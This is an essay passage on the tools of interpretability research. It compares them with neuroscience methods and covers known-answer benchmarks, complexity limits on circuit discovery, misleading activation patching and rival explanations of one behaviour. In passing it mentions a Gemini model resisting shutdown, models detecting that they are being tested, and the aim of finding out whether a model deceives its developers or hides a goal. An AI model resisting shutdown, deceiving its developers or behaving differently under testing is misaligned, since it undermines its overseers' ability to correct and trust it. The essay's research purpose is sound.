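Researchers can also build a network whose workings they already know. Tracr, a program that Google DeepMind released in 2023, converts a short piece of code into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. Researchers can then check whether a new interpretability tool recovers the code. The weights look quite unlike those that training produces, so InterpBench, a later benchmark, instead uses networks trained to follow a chosen circuit.

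Interpretability researchers can find a serious fault in a tool before anyone else adopts it, whereas biologists usually have to use a new method for years before they learn how far to trust it. Of all the differences, this one most favours building tools. But researchers can easily miss the chance to find faults early. SAEs had been popular for three years before a test on artificial data showed that they recovered few of its features.

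In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022), the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay proposes that her field test its methods on ordinary trained networks that nobody understands, rather than on hand-made ones. Researchers who already know how a network works may steer the analysis towards that answer without noticing. Hand-made networks also tend to contain simple mechanisms that people already expect. Lindsay suggests that researchers should use a tool to form a hypothesis about a network, then run an experiment that would come out differently if the hypothesis were wrong. The ideal experiment is often impossible in an animal.

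Some trusted ideas from neuroscience have held up poorly when applied to artificial networks. Neuroscientists long assumed that a neuron sharply tuned to one thing must be important for the task. In several studies that Lindsay cites, sharp tuning mattered much less than expected and was sometimes associated with worse performance.

Interpretability needs both kinds of test. A tool that fails to find a known answer probably doesn't work, but one that finds it may work only on networks built to suit it.

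### Cheap rivals and a changing subject

An interpretability researcher can ask a language model to explain itself, read its written reasoning, or reword the prompt and run it a thousand times, whereas a neuroscientist can't ask a mouse why it turned a wheel. The model's explanation may be false, but rewording the prompt is often enough to check it, as with Gemini's resistance to shutdown. A new instrument therefore has to outperform methods that are already quick and easy, which the first electrodes did not have to do. This supports the DeepMind team's advice to try simple methods first. New instruments are easier to justify when researchers can't trust what the model says or does, for instance when it can detect that it is being tested.

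Tools for studying neural networks are also quicker to make. Researchers first used channelrhodopsin-2 to wake a mouse in 2007, four years after it became known. A researcher can compute a steering vector in an afternoon, and language models already label SAE features and carry out audits. If a tool takes weeks to build, funders have less reason to commit years of funding before knowing which questions it will help answer, and they lose less if it fails. But researchers can then produce tools faster than they test them.

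Neural networks also change faster than brains. A mouse's brain will work the same way in ten years, while AI companies replace their best models every few months. Olah writes that he and his collaborators all know neuron 4c:447 in InceptionV1 as a car detector, and that they have thousands of such footholds for exploring the rest of the network. They lose this advantage if they switch to another model, but if they stay with InceptionV1, it falls further behind the models people use. This favours tools that work on new models over catalogues of what was found in old ones.

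Findings may also transfer if different networks learn the same things. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) reviews evidence that they often do. For example, image generators with different designs produced almost identical pictures when they started from the same noise. The internal activity of language models and vision models also grows more alike as the models improve, although recent work has found that this result depends heavily on how one measures similarity.

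Finally, interpretability researchers may have little time. Amodei says understanding how models work is of "overriding importance", and Anthropic aims to detect most problems in models by 2027. An instrument that took six years to build and then sped up research for thirty would be valuable to a neuroscientist, but no use to someone who has to decide within three years whether a model is safe. Short deadlines favour questions that existing tools can answer, though Gao's worry that a fix nobody understands may fail on the next model still applies.

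### Too many possible experiments

Other difficulties are the same for brains and networks. In *Trading places*, published by The Transmitter, the neuroscientist Samuel Gershman reviews results suggesting that some of these difficulties are severe. For example, the number of experiments needed to fully understand a circuit can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

Ramaswamy (2019), in *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*, proved a result of this kind for brains. Suppose an experimenter knows an animal's complete wiring, can silence any set of neurons, and wants the smallest set that still produces a behaviour when all the others are silent. With n neurons there are 2ⁿ sets to consider. For the worm's 302 neurons that is

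2³⁰² ≈ 8 × 10⁹⁰

which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A clever method might skip most of these sets. Ramaswamy showed that no method can always do so efficiently unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. Few computer scientists believe that. (Strictly, the assumption that P and NP differ rules out only costs that grow like n² or n³. Exponential growth needs a stronger assumption, which many computer scientists also accept.)

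Most animals have more neurons than they live seconds, so neuroscientists don't have time to test every neuron one by one in a single animal. A mouse has about 70 million neurons and lives for about 60 million seconds, so even an experiment every second wouldn't cover each neuron once. This limit doesn't apply to an artificial network, because researchers can copy it and run the copies in parallel. But no number of copies would make 2³⁰² experiments possible.

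Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved similar results for simple artificial networks. Finding a small circuit that reproduces the network's output on even one input is intractable in general. Many related problems are also intractable, including some that require only an approximate answer. Making the network shallower doesn't remove the difficulty.

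They also found easier questions that are still useful. One is to find a circuit that may contain unnecessary neurons but includes at least one known breaking point, a neuron whose removal stops the circuit from working. Such a circuit can be found by switching off the neurons one after another, in any order. The complete network produces the behaviour and a network with every neuron off doesn't, so at some step the behaviour must stop. The neurons that were on just before that step form the circuit, and the one switched off at that step is a breaking point. The search takes at most one test per neuron.

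Both proofs are about the worst case, and the networks people care about may be easier to explain. The proofs are good evidence that no tool will find the simplest explanation every time, but they don't show that researchers will rarely find a good one. The easier questions suggest that it helps to look for explanations that meet weaker requirements.

### Crediting the wrong part

Interventions can also mislead. In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", saves the activity of one component, and copies it into the same component while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris", the component seems to carry the location. Researchers often copy only the activity along one direction, hoping to isolate a single feature.

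Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can go wrong. Suppose a component's activity consists of two numbers. The first is 2 for the Eiffel Tower and 0 for the Colosseum, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second could change the answer, but it is 0 for both. Copying the whole activity from the Eiffel Tower to the Colosseum replaces (0, 0) with (2, 0), which doesn't change the answer. Copying only the part along the diagonal, where the two numbers are equal, gives (1, 1) instead, and the answer changes because the second number is now 1. The patch has activated a dormant pathway that the model wasn't using for either landmark, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model stores locations along the diagonal.

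Makelov and colleagues found directions of this kind in real language models. They also found a direction that did carry the information it seemed to, and confirmed this with further experiments on a well-studied circuit. Wu and colleagues disputed their interpretation, arguing in part that a direction that reliably changes the output is useful for prediction and control. That is a good answer for practical tasks, but a weaker one for understanding how the model works.

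*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) similarly found that tracing where a model stores a fact doesn't show which layer to edit to change it. One possible explanation is that an edit can succeed by activating a dormant pathway, regardless of where the fact is stored.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain why a learned part of a model's activity often changes the output more than the whole does. They prove that the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. In the two-number example, copying along the other diagonal gives (1, −1), which pushes the answer just as far the other way, so the two effects cancel.

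The usual training method rewards a large effect, so it tends to find such parts. When the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B judged film reviews, one learned direction moved its answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Tanyel and Ayvaz removed most of the excess by changing only the training objective, so that it rewarded matching the effect of the real input. They recommend comparing every learned effect with the effect of copying the whole state, which requires no training.

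The freedom Olah describes, to change anything in a network, makes this problem worse in one way. Neuroscientists can push a brain into unnatural states with light, but interpretability researchers can push a network's activity in any direction, including ones in which it never normally moves. Tools need checks like this one more when intervening is easier.

### Several explanations for one behaviour

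Even perfect interventions might leave researchers with too many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, a function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1, then whether only the second is.

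The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to test every possible circuit. Of these circuits, 85 computed XOR perfectly on their own. The researchers then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched the intermediate steps. A match counted as perfect if changing a step always had the same effect as changing the matching neurons. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms.

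Adding neurons made the problem worse. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions. This is mildly encouraging because language models perform many tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

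Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these networks are very different from language models. Some of the circuits may also differ only by a neuron that has no effect. But the conflicting algorithms are harder to dismiss because they passed a strict causal test.

More varied experiments can rule out some explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a network that copies its input to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the network's behaviour, and so does one with only B. Preferring the smaller circuit doesn't help, since they are the same size. But if a researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, and the circuit with only B wrongly predicts 0. The same experiment on B rules out the circuit with only A. The researcher knows which two neurons to change in this example, but in a large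 network, finding the right experiment usually requires some idea of the rival explanations.

How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Any explanation that predicts a model's output well will do if the goal is prediction, but finding out whether the model is deceiving its developers requires choosing between explanations that agree on everything tested so far. Starting from a question at least makes clear which explanations researchers need to tell apart, while a general catalogue does not.

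### Would a theory of training help?

Lindsay mentions that some scientists would give up looking for a simple account of what a trained network does and describe how it came to be that way. This is an attractive idea for artificial networks, because developers know the data, the objective and the rule that changes the weights. In its simplest form the rule is

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

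where the gradient is the direction in which the network's error rises fastest, and η sets the size of each step. Neuroscientists have to guess at the equivalents for a brain. Simon and colleagues write that nothing about the learning process is hidden, so the obstacle to a theory is complexity. They call the theory they expect "learning mechanics". It would predict averages and overall patterns, much as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule.

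Its best practical result so far concerns the step size η. The best value normally changes with a network's width, and finding it by trial and error on a large model is expensive. Theorists worked out how to scale a network's settings so that the best value stays nearly the same as the width changes, which lets developers find it on a small model and use it on a large one.

Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and interpretability to biology. They think learning mechanics could show when interpretability's assumptions hold, including those behind SAEs. It might also explain why particular circuits form during training, much as evolution explains why animals have the organs they do.

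*Quick Paper Review*, a response on the Alignment Forum, objects that the theory has had little practical use. It argues that even the result about step size could have come from experiments or simple toy models. It also argues that a theory of averages offers no hope of finding the algorithm inside a particular network, so it can't be used to audit one. In the comments, a reader suggested that a theory of data is missing, because what a network learns must reflect the structure of its training data. The reviewer replied that toy models of superposition had already achieved more with much simpler mathematics, since they led to versions of SAEs that at least one leading AI company uses in production.

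The objection about auditing is convincing, because a hidden goal is a fact about one model and a theory of typical models won't reveal it. The objection is less convincing against the hope of testing what SAEs assume, because those assumptions are general claims about what training produces. If theorists could say when the assumptions hold, researchers would know whether an SAE suits a network before training one. For now this is mostly a plan, and tool-builders still have to train an SAE to find out.
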